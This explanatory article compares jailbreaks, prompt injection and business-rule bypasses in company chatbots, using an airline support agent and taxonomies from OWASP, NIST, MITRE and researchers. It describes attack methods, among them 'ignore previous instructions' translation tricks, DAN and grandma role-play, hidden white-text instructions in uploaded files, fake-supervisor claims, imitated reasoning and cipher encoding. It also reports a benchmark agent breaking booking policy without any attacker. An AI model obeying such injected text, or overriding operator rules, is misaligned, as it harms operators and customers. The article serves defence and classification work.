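# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the bypassing of business rules in company chatbots and agents

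## How a company's chatbot gets its rules

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to drop the safety limits its developer trained into it. Prompt injection is an input that overrides the instructions of the application or person the model is working for. Both matter to any company whose customers use its language model, because the company usually adds its own rules about which subjects the chatbot may discuss, what discounts it may offer and who may get a refund. A customer who gets the chatbot to break those rules may obtain things the company never meant to give.

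Security practitioners consider prompt injection a high risk. It again came first in the list of risks to language-model applications that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published in August (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). The ranking is based mostly on a vote. Respan (2026), which sells tests for such risks, notes that prompt injection would fall out of the top ten if OWASP counted only recorded incidents. The project's leaders attribute the low number of incidents to the effort companies already put into defence.

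IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* traces the first report of prompt injection to May 2022, when researchers at the company Preamble privately told OpenAI about the flaw. On 11 September the data scientist Riley Goodside showed it in public. He asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published the next day, Willison (2022) named the flaw after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Within the week, strangers got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, built to answer posts about remote work, to threaten the president. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the text reaches the model through a web page or document.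 "Jailbreak" is an older word for removing a phone maker's restrictions. Users applied it to chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when they shared prompts such as "Do Anything Now" to get the model to play a character with no rules.

### One sequence of text

An airline's support desk is a convenient example, partly because researchers have already built one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a booking database with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a policy for staff to follow, and thirteen tools. A tool is a function the model can call, and an agent is a model that uses tools over several steps to carry out a task. A simplified version of the airline needs three tools, to look up, rebook and refund a booking, and one rule, that the cheapest fares are not refundable.

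The airline is the operator, meaning the company that builds an application on a language model and writes its instructions. Before the model replies, the airline's software puts together one long text. It begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which contain the refund rule and a description of the tools. The customer's message follows. If the reply depends on the booking details, the model writes the name of the look-up tool and the booking number. The software then pauses the model, runs the look-up, adds the result to the end of the text and returns the full text to the model to continue. The software also adds the contents of any file the customer uploads to this text.

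OpenAI (2025) documents how messages are joined together for its gpt-oss models. Each message starts with a special marker, followed by the name of a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The operator's instructions go in the developer message, which is what most people mean by "system prompt", while the message that OpenAI labels "system" holds such things as the current date. The documentation also ranks the roles in case their instructions conflict. Software converts all the messages into a single list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ends the list with the opening of a new assistant message. The model produces its reply by predicting the tokens that come next.

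A careful operator can stop customers from typing the markers themselves, but nothing in the system forces the model to treat the words inside a tool message as information rather than as an order. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the customer's text separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such division; there is "only ever 'next token'". Willison had hoped in 2022 for an equivalent of the parameterised query, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build one with current designs.

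Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the telephone network once had the same weakness. It carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. This worked until a new standard gave the signals their own channel in the 1980s.

Models learn from role markers, but how much is an open question. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activations, which role the model was assigning to each token. They trained it on identical web text wrapped in different markers, so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. The reasoning passages scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct markers, 83 percent with the markers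 removed, and 85 percent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's, so the style of the text had more influence than its label. This was one conversation with one small model, but Ye and colleagues got a similar result in several models when they labelled user-style text as tool output.

### Four places for a limit

Where an operator puts the refund rule determines what an attacker needs to break it.

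| Where the limit lives | Who writes it | Who can change it | Can words alone defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model's developer | The developer, by retraining; sometimes the operator, by fine-tuning | Yes |
| System prompt | The operator | The operator, by editing a text | Yes |
| Filter around the model | The developer, the operator or a vendor | Whoever runs the filter | Often, by rewording |
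| Code behind a tool | The operator's programmers | The operator, by releasing new software | No, unless the code relies on the customer's word |

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in any application. The airline receives it with the model and has no text to edit, although fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can weaken or remove the refusals. One such refusal was at issue in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5 over what the company called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to accounts collected by Willison (2026), the model had refused to review some code for security flaws, then gave similar help when testers presented the job as a repair. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the government's report, thought the model had behaved as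 intended. The limit in dispute was Anthropic's rather than an operator's, and it would have applied equally in an airline's chat window.

A rule in the system prompt is easy to write or change, but it works only if the model follows it. Models can break such rules even when nobody is attacking them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran an agent on *τ²-bench*, a successor to the airline test, with the policy in its system prompt and simulated customers who were not trying to trick it. Of the tool calls that changed a booking, 66.3 percent broke the policy, or 36.8 percent on a looser reading of the rule about asking the customer to confirm. The tools still carried out the forbidden calls. The agent ran on a small open model with 26 billion parameters, and the best models of 2026 may well break fewer rules, but the rules would still depend on the model following them. According to Respan's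 summary, OWASP advises operators never to use the system prompt as a security control.

Filters are separate from the model and check the text going into or out of it. Some are lists of forbidden phrases, and others are models themselves. Yu and colleagues mention Llama Guard, which checks prompts and answers against a list of harms, and NeMo Guardrails, which lets an operator script the permitted course of a conversation. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Filters that are models can also be tricked. As early as 2022, Willison's post included a text that caused a detector to report no attack. IBM points out that filters also block innocent customers. In the airline's case, a filter that reads only the conversation may fail to flag a polite exchange that ends in a forbidden refund.

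The last place for rules is ordinary program code, which runs when the model calls a tool. The shop that Yao and colleagues built alongside their airline has a tool for exchanging goods. It reads the order's status from the database, which stays the same however persuasive the customer is, and returns an error unless the order has been delivered. It also checks that the new item is a version of the same product and that the balance on any gift card used for payment covers the price difference.

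Programmers call this kind of code business logic. It encodes the company's rules about who may do what, in which order and at what price. Security testers were looking for flaws in it long before chatbots. A typical flaw lets a shopper use one discount code twice, or skip from the basket to the delivery page without paying. The attacker sends well-formed requests and uses only steps the program offers. The attack works because the programmers forgot a check.

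The airline half of *τ-bench* enforces some rules in code and deliberately relies on the agent to follow its written instructions for others. The booking tool rejects a payment method that is not on the customer's profile. The rules on changes and cancellations exist only in the written policy, with the warning "The API does not check these for the agent" (the API is the set of tools). *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps that warning for flight changes.

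Code can check only what the company has on record. The benchmark's full policy allows a refund on an economy ticket if the customer bought insurance and then fell ill. A program can confirm the insurance, but in an automated support desk the model has to judge the customer's story or paperwork about the illness.

### Three requests to the airline

A guardrail is any measure for keeping a model's behaviour within limits, whether safety training, a rule in the system prompt or a filter. A business rule is a limit the operator sets for commercial or legal reasons. A business-rule bypass gets an application to say or do something its operator's rules forbid, whether or not the result is harmful in itself.

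*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of more than twenty public collections of attack texts, defines prompt injection in terms of the model's input, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, such as documents and tool results. In a prompt injection, the attacker places a text x in this input so that the model treats x as an instruction with high authority, and the response then violates the policy in s or the user's original intent. The injection is direct if x is in u and indirect if it is in d. The survey defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training, wherever the text is placed. Specialists dispute both definitions and disagree most about whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection.

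If a customer asks the airline's agent how to build a bomb that airport scanners would miss, the model refuses because of its safety training, even if the airline wrote no rule about this. It would also refuse in a bank's application or with no system prompt at all. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway.

Another customer holds one of the cheapest tickets, has changed plans and wants a refund. Paying it would not be harmful, and a rival airline might do so gladly, so only this airline's own rule prevents it. If the customer types something that the agent mistakes for a new instruction from the airline, and the agent pays, that is both a direct prompt injection and a business-rule bypass. The customer could also simply lie. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker for the *τ-bench* airline whose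 tactics include claiming insurance it never bought and not mentioning the fare class. A lie like that fits the definition of injection poorly, because it gives the agent a false fact but leaves the airline's instructions in force, though the airline loses the same amount of money.

In the remaining case, the chat looks harmless. A customer asks for a refund on medical grounds and uploads a doctor's certificate. The file includes a message to the agent, in white type, that the airline has already approved the payment. David C describes the same trick with a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's software will read. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives as data. The customer may have planted the line, or a fraudster may have sent an unsuspecting passenger a file with an instruction to move the booking, which would make the passenger a victim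 along with the airline. If the file instead carried the request for the bomb design, worded to get past the model's refusal, the text would still be an indirect injection because of its route, but its target would also make it a jailbreak.

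## Whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection

When a file makes the airline's agent explain how to build a bomb, the text in that file is both an injection and a jailbreak. Specialists disagree about how the two terms relate. OWASP counts jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. Willison (2024) considers them separate attacks with separate targets. Damianakis and Psounis think the two overlap, but that either can happen without the other.

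### One category for both

OWASP's 2025 list called jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection". SC Media, a trade publication, described it as the subset of techniques that get a model to ignore its safety protocols altogether. According to Respan's summary, the August 2026 edition keeps the classification but narrows it to direct injections, typed by the user or someone with the user's access, that aim to make the model violate its safety protocols. If a stranger hid the bomb request in a file that a passenger uploaded without reading, it would be an indirect injection and, strictly, not a jailbreak, though the answer would be just as dangerous.

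A jailbreak counts as a prompt injection under OWASP's definition, which covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. An airline that uses a model for customer support does not intend it to explain how to make bombs, so any text that gets it to do so is an injection, whether the guardrail that failed was the model's training or the airline's own instructions. In both cases, the airline's software sends the model a single list of tokens, and the attacker can influence the model only by choosing some of them.

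The two attacks also share techniques. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, lists ways a user can attack a model through its prompt and notes that many of them serve several aims. Some make the model's habit of following instructions conflict with its safety goals, by telling it to begin its answer with agreement, forbidding it to use the language of refusal, or giving it a character to play. Others put the request in a form that the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher, Morse code or a less common language. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, begins its list of strategies with telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, the same technique Goodside used on GPT-3.

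Researchers often study the two together. In *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine*, Pathade (2025) sorted more than 1,400 adversarial prompts and analysed their success against GPT-4, Claude 2 and two open models. The paper describes both prompt injection and jailbreaks as attacks that "override alignment safeguards". This description suits a study of safety training, but it leaves out injections such as the airline refund, where the model has no such safeguard to override.

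Work on role confusion by Ye and colleagues gives better evidence that jailbreaks and prompt injection share a mechanism. Using a classifier, they found that the role the model assigned to a text depended more on the text's style than on its label. They also tested an attack in which the user's message imitates the model's private reasoning, including a conclusion that policy permits a forbidden request. Willison reports that the attack worked on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, among others. When the researchers reworded the passages to look less like reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. The attack is a jailbreak because it defeats the model's safety training. It works because the model mistakes the user's words for text from a more trusted source, which is also how prompt injection works.

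The finding does not cover every jailbreak. A user who writes a request in Morse code is not pretending that it comes from someone else. If the request succeeds, it is probably because the model learned to refuse it in plain English but not in Morse code.

OWASP's definition also covers cases that are not attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the input may come from a legitimate user as well as a malicious one. The agent that Yu and colleagues tested often broke the airline's policy for simulated customers who were not trying to trick it. If any input that leads the agent to do something the airline did not want counts as an injection, the term also covers ordinary mistakes, and an engineer can no longer tell from it what went wrong.

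### Two attacks on two targets

Willison's post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, opens with a complaint that people keep using the first term when they mean the second. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications built on language models, and jailbreaking is a class of attacks on the safety filters built into the models themselves. Prompt injection works by concatenating, or joining end to end, untrusted user input and the developer's trusted prompt. Willison's test is that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection".

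The test follows from the comparison with SQL injection, in which a program joins a visitor's text to a programmer's command. An administrator who logs in to the database and types a destructive command has not performed an SQL injection, because no program joined that command to anything. Likewise, a person who asks a model with no system prompt how to build a bomb wrote the model's entire input. The model may answer when it should refuse, but the request has not overridden anyone else's instructions.

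A developer could solve either jailbreaks or prompt injection and still face the other, which suggests that neither is merely a kind of the other. If a model never gave harmful help, however cleverly a user asked, a customer could still talk it into refunding a non-refundable ticket. If a model always followed the operator's instructions over the customer's, the refund rule would hold. But with weak safety training, the model might still tell a customer how to build a bomb if the airline had not thought to forbid it.

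Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, used to consider jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he recalls thinking of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the case where the bad thing broke a company's terms of service. A discussion on X changed his mind. Goodside had posted an attack that used invisible text, and a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter asked whether it counted as prompt injection. Willison replied with his distinction between the two terms, and Kai Greshake, who had helped to describe indirect injection, drew a diagram of it.

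Schulhoff also explains that he could not find agreed definitions when he was writing the paper on HackAPrompt, so he based his earlier ones on what he took to be the community's consensus. His old view therefore reflected common usage rather than an argument about how the attacks work. This is a reason for caution about the many papers that treat jailbreaks as injections, since some of them may also rest on common usage.

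Under his new definitions, which are close to Willison's, prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions, while jailbreaking gets past the model's safety mechanisms. He also describes jailbreaking as an attack on a model "without any developer instructions". That cannot be right for company chatbots, which nearly always have a system prompt and can still be jailbroken. Nor does it fit his own example, ChatGPT, which runs with instructions from OpenAI. His statement elsewhere that jailbreaking "doesn't necessarily" override existing instructions is easier to defend.

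Willison's test is also less useful inside a company's application than outside one. The airline's software joins every customer message to the system prompt, even a question about a flight time. Concatenation is necessary for prompt injection, but its presence does not show that an injection has happened. The test does rule out injection against the bare model, where no strings are joined. When a customer asks the airline's agent about bombs, the strings are joined and the attack targets safety training, so the test alone cannot settle whether the attack is also an injection.

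### How NIST and MITRE sort them

NIST classes both as direct prompting attacks, a broader term for any attack that the system's main user makes through the prompt. Such an attack is a direct prompt injection when the user's instructions follow more trusted ones, such as the system prompt, and a jailbreak when the user intends to get around restrictions on the model's output. An attack can meet one definition without the other, or it can meet both, as in NIST's example of an attacker who injects a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt. NIST's glossary, like Willison, defines prompt injection by concatenation.

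NIST does not keep to this everywhere. Its advice on defences recommends safety training to make harmful capabilities harder to reach "through direct prompt injection", although by its own definitions a user could reach them without any injection. NIST also defines jailbreaks more broadly than Willison does. The restrictions an attacker might circumvent include system prompts as well as safety training, and either the model's developer or the company that deploys it may have set them. A customer who gets a support bot to discuss a forbidden subject could therefore count as having jailbroken it. NIST classifies manipulating an agent's tools separately, as a violation of the system's integrity, and that category would cover a customer who manipulates an agent into actually paying a refund.

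MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists the two attacks separately in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. The *LLM Prompt Injection* entry describes malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions. The jailbreak entry covers any way of getting a model to drop its safety behaviour "and/or guardrails", and some of these methods need no special prompt. For example, someone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or remove the part responsible for refusals, so that it answers harmful requests even when they are asked directly.

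This would refute the inclusive view if such alterations were jailbreaks in the usual sense, but most writers use "jailbreak" to mean an input. OWASP's list of ten risks is consistent with that usage. Respan's summary of the list places fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour under a different risk, data and model poisoning. NIST also has a separate name for it, "fine-tuning circumvention". The altered model shows that refusals can fail without any injected text, but it does not settle how to classify attacks that use text.

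The entries in ATLAS also overlap. MITRE's *Direct* entry covers injections typed by the user and lists generating harmful content as one example of their purpose, so a jailbreak by prompt can belong under both that entry and the one on jailbreaks. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, writes that OWASP and MITRE both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OWASP does, but the catalogue number Pillar cites for MITRE belongs to the separate jailbreak entry. These differences can mislead a company that follows several of the guides. OWASP (2026) advertises that its new list maps each risk to the NIST and MITRE frameworks, which distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection differently than OWASP does.

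### Target and mechanism

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training. They define a prompt injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted input. Under these definitions, neither is a kind of the other, but a single attack can be both, much as a thief can steal a car by picking its lock.

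Their notation makes the second definition more exact. Adding the attacker's text x to the input C = ⟨s, u, d⟩ (system prompt, user's message and outside data) gives a new input, T(C, x), and the model produces a response R. A judge then decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the policy in force. The attacker wants the x with the best chance of success:

sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R ∼ LLM(T(C, x))

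Here V is the model's vocabulary and k is the length of x in tokens. The expression contains a probability because the same input can produce different responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Attackers can't try them all, so they reuse constructions that have worked before, which helps to explain why the texts of jailbreaks and prompt injections look so alike. Damianakis and Psounis leave collections of purely harmful requests out of their survey, but they include role-play, the suppression of refusals and strings of nonsense wherever people also use them for injection. All three techniques began in jailbreak research.

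A direct injection can override only the system prompt, s, because the attacker writes the user message, u. An indirect injection can also override an innocent user's wishes. If a user sends a harmful request to a model with no system prompt, there is nothing to override, so the attack is not an injection "however it is phrased".

Damianakis and Psounis give examples of injections that break only the application's rules, such as extracting a confidential system prompt, making a support bot recommend a competitor and getting a translation tool to produce code. They also give the example of the "grandma" exploit, in which the user asks the model to play a grandmother who recites forbidden information. This is a jailbreak without an injection if the model has no system prompt.

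The table compares the three views on six cases, assuming that the attack succeeds each time.

| Case | Inclusive view (OWASP) | Separating view (Willison) | Overlap view (Damianakis and Psounis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request to a model with no system prompt | Jailbreak, and therefore injection | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| A support bot made to write code against its instructions | Injection | Injection | Injection |
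| A confidential system prompt leaked in a chat | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| A refund won by a false story | Arguably injection | Doubtful | Not injection, unless the story also works as an instruction |
| An instruction hidden in an email that an assistant reads | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| A harmful request inside a company's bot | Jailbreak, and therefore injection | Jailbreak; the test leaves injection open | Jailbreak, and also injection if it overrides the system prompt |

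The views agree on three of the six cases, including the hidden email, which most worries companies whose agents read messages from strangers. They disagree about the bare model because it has no application to attack. For the company bot, the answer under the overlap view depends on the system prompt. A customer who gets the bomb explanation from the airline's agent has defeated the safety training, and has also defeated the airline's instructions if they told the agent to discuss only travel.

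Two of the easier rows also depend on details. A support bot that writes code breaks a rule only if the operator set one against it, and many operators may never have considered the possibility. A leaked system prompt may not have come from the model at all, since MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* notes that an attacker may also find the prompt in a configuration file.

The overlap view is the most useful of the three for a company chatbot, because it separates which limit failed from how the attacker got past it. A defender of OWASP's view could reply that safety training works like a standing instruction from the model's developer, so a jailbreak also overrides a trusted instruction. Whether this describes what models learn well depends on how they rank the sources of their instructions, not on how the terms are defined.

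### Refunds and plain lies

Security writers often call the bypass of a business rule a "jailbreak". Mindgard, which sells security tests, gives the example of a support bot that is told not to discuss refunds and to send customers to human staff. A user finds a "jailbreak" that gets the bot to promise a refund for an expensive purchase. Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, uses the visitor who manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot as its example of a jailbreak. IBM describes jailbreaking as a way to get past safeguards that developers write into their system prompts.

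None of these examples has to involve safety training, because promising a refund or a cheap car isn't the kind of harm developers train models to avoid. They are at most prompt injections under the definitions of Willison and of Damianakis and Psounis. NIST and MITRE offer some support for the looser use of "jailbreak", since both say a jailbreak can defeat an operator's restrictions. But that usage can mislead a reader who learns that someone "jailbroke" a shop's chatbot. The reader may conclude that the model's developer failed to make it safe, when the request may have broken only the shop's instructions.

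The false story is harder to classify than the other attacks. A customer who falsely claims to have bought insurance, as the automated attacker built by Nakash and colleagues did, leaves the airline's rules in force but gets the agent to apply them to false facts.

The comparison with SQL injection suggests that a lie such as "I bought insurance" is not an injection. A teenager who types a false date of birth into a website also puts untrusted text into a trusted program, but this is not SQL injection, because the program still treats the date as a date. Damianakis and Psounis require that the model treat x as an instruction with high authority, and the lie is not an instruction. Their formula is looser, since the judge's verdict depends only on the attacker's objective and the policy. A lie can obtain a forbidden refund just as a fake command can, so only the requirement stated in their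 prose excludes the lie.

Whether the lie is an injection under OWASP's definition depends on whether "behaviour" means the agent's decision or its result. The result was unintended, since the airline did not want to refund an uninsured passenger, and this counts in favour of calling the lie an injection. But the decision followed the airline's intention, which was to pay passengers who have insurance and fall ill, because the agent treated this passenger as one of them.

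Some lies do amount to prompt injection, such as when a customer falsely claims to be a supervisor and says the airline has waived the fare rules. The lie is about who is speaking and what authority they have, and an agent that obeys has accepted a customer's instruction as if the airline had issued it. Damianakis and Psounis would count this as an injection, because they include the apparent source of an instruction among the things an injection can falsify. They also include the reason an attacker gives for complying, which makes the boundary less clear. A sad story attached to a demand for an exception is partly a factual claim and partly pressure to break the rule.

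It matters more to the airline whether the agent could have checked what the customer said. A programmer can prevent the loss when a customer falsely claims to have insurance, but a forged doctor's certificate is a kind of fraud that airlines faced before they had chatbots.

### Who repairs the fault, and who pays for the report

Naming an attack after the limit it breaks also helps show who can fix it. If the airline's agent gives a customer bomb instructions, the lasting fix is for the model's developer to train it better. The airline can prevent forbidden refunds itself by making the refund tool check the fare, and more training against harmful requests would do little to stop them. The division is not complete, because developers can also train models to resist injection, but the airline doesn't need to wait for that when its own programmers can block the payment.

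The leaked system prompt needs a different repair. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026) repeats OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover whatever the operator puts in the model's hidden context, and to design the application so that such a discovery does little damage. A leak that reveals only a polite tone of voice needs no repair, but if it reveals a password, the operator has to change the password and keep the new one out of the prompt.

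Loose labels can also mislead buyers. Pillar Security complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some combination. Pillar sells its own product, but the complaint is reasonable. An airline that wants to protect its refunds would need to see how a filter performs against attempts to obtain refunds, because a good score against jailbreaks is little evidence of that.

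Whether a company treats a reported problem as a security flaw can depend on the label. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities and reporting them privately. HackerDNA, which teaches security testing, advises readers to check the rules first, because many programmes still exclude model behaviour, or accept prompt injection only if the tester can show an effect on a connected system. This is a general account, and each programme sets its own terms.

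Under rules of that kind, the consequence of an attack matters more than its category. A tester who gets the airline's bot to write a computer program, or even to describe a bomb, has changed only the text in a chat window and might receive nothing, whereas getting it to pay a forbidden refund makes a connected system move money. If a false claim about insurance is enough to trigger the refund, the tester might do better to report a missing check in the refund tool, without using the terms "jailbreak" or "prompt injection".

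HackerDNA warns that injecting prompts into another company's assistant without permission is unauthorised access, which prosecutors can pursue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain. It advises testers to get explicit written authorisation or stay within the published scope of a bounty programme.

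## The view that both attacks exploit one failure to rank instructions

Some researchers think the names "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" matter less than what the attacks have in common. A model reads text from several sources and should obey some over others. In this view, both attacks succeed because the model follows text from a lower-ranked source instead of a rule from a higher-ranked one. The bomb request and the forbidden refund differ mainly in whose rule the model breaks.

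Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaked system prompts all happened because language models gave every instruction full authority, even one from a stranger's web page. They compared this to an operating system giving ordinary programs the same unlimited power over a computer as its own core code. Operating systems normally give those programs much less.

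*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) restates the idea with five levels. It borrows the "no write up" rule from older computer security work, which bars a less trusted source from altering what a more trusted one controls. It also treats a violation at the top level as more severe than one at the bottom. On that scale, the bomb instructions are a worse failure than the refund, although both have the same cause.

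### From the developer's rules down to a web page

The authority order determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Damianakis and Psounis drew up the tiers below from several AI companies' documents. The table adds the nearest level in OpenAI's scheme and an example from the airline.

| Tier | OpenAI's level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Root | The model developer's fixed rules and safety training | No help with building bombs |
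| Full | System | The system message of the company that provides the model | Stricter limits for younger users |
| High | Developer | The operator's instructions and tool descriptions | No refunds on the cheapest fares |
| Medium | User | The customer's messages | A request for a refund |
| Low or none | No authority | The model's own earlier replies | A refund the agent promised by mistake |
| None | No authority | Tool results, web pages and uploaded files | A doctor's certificate |

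Damianakis and Psounis place jailbreaks at the top tier and prompt injection at the tiers below it. A business-rule bypass defeats a rule at the operator's tier. The customer who poses as the airline attacks that rule from one tier below, and the attack that uses the hidden line in the certificate comes from the bottom tier. They caution that the tiers are a summary, not a standard. Companies differ in how they rank a model's earlier replies, and under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, tool descriptions are untrusted by default.

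OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a procedure for applying the order. The model should rank each instruction in the Spec and the conversation by its source. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one, or that a later message of the same rank replaces. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, so no message can override them. In one example, a system message tells the model that it is in a testing mode and should comply with everything, but the model should still refuse a prohibited request. Below the user, OpenAI adds a level of guidelines, which are defaults that even a hint can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing.

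Several of OpenAI's examples concern business rules. A car dealer's bot should decline when a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. A maths tutoring bot whose operator forbids giving away answers should keep to hints, even if the pupil orders it to solve the problem. Neither request is dangerous, but the model should refuse both because the operator outranks the user. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude because it believes those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. In March 2026, OpenAI said it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to what is good for society, because that would leave the company judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

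Files and tool results have no authority of their own, but someone higher in the ranking can grant it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells an agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The agent should notice that some of the steps look wrong, such as turning off two-factor authentication, and ask before it acts. The ranking alone would not protect this user, because the user gave the page authority and the model also has to judge what the user meant to permit.

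On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". In one revision, OpenAI moved agents' duty to control side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion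 that it makes no practical difference.

Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The Spec's ranking of instructions is therefore OpenAI's goal, and an operator cannot assume that a model will follow it.

### Teaching a model the order

Wallace and colleagues tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to rank instructions in this order. Most of what users ask for is what the operator wants, so the training examples had to show the model when to follow a lower-ranked instruction as well as when not to. For example, a car dealer's bot should still speak Spanish if a customer asks it to.

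For instructions that agree, they had a model write a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. They placed the parts at different levels, so the system prompt might ask for a poem and the user might ask for Spanish. The correct answer was the one the model would have given if the whole request had been at the top level.

For conflicting instructions, they had a model write system prompts with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages designed to trick a model into breaking those rules. The correct answer was the one the model would have given if it had never seen the trick, or a refusal if there was no sensible way to continue.

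They treated narrow tasks such as translation and summarising more strictly. A summariser should summarise whatever text arrives, so any instruction inside that text counts as a conflict. To produce correct answers, they gave a model an extra warning to treat such instructions as part of the data, and discarded the answers in which it obeyed them anyway. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the remaining answers without the warning, so it would learn to behave as if the warning were there.

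For web browsing, they trained an attacking model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it misled the model that read them. The correct answer was again the one the target model would have given without the planted instructions. They also trained the target model to refuse requests for its system prompt but to answer harmless questions about it, such as whether it had a browser. They deliberately left jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser out of the training, to test whether it would still help against them.

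They compared the result with a copy of the model that had the same general training but none of these examples. Resistance improved in every main test, by as much as 63 percent for attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34 percent on the kinds of attack they had left out of the training, including by more than 30 percent on jailbreaks. General ability stayed about the same. The trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as well as the other copy in most tests, but did worse on harmless questions about its system prompt and on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

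The jailbreak results support the single-failure view less strongly than they seem to. A model taught only to rank instructions also became harder to jailbreak, but according to the appendix, Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak text in the system message, which held the highest rank in their scheme. Learning only to put the system message above the user would not have made a model resist that text.

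The model may have learned to treat its safety training as a rule that outranks every message, or it may have learned to refuse text that looks like an attack. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, which favours the second explanation, but one experiment on an old model is not enough to decide between them.

### Mistaking the source of a text

A model can follow a lower-ranked source over a higher-ranked one because it gives every source the same weight, as Wallace and colleagues argued in 2024. It can also do so if it ranks the sources correctly but mistakes one for another. Ye and colleagues point out that a model's answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so they measured its internal activations.

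Their classifier reads the list of numbers, h, that represents a token, t, at one layer of the model. It converts the list into a probability for each of five roles: system, user, private reasoning, reply to the user, and tool result. For private reasoning, the score is

reasoning score(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

Ye and colleagues tested whether the markers govern how a model sorts text by relabelling the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool results. In four models, the words still scored between 76 and 88 percent as user text, and never more than 20 percent as tool text.

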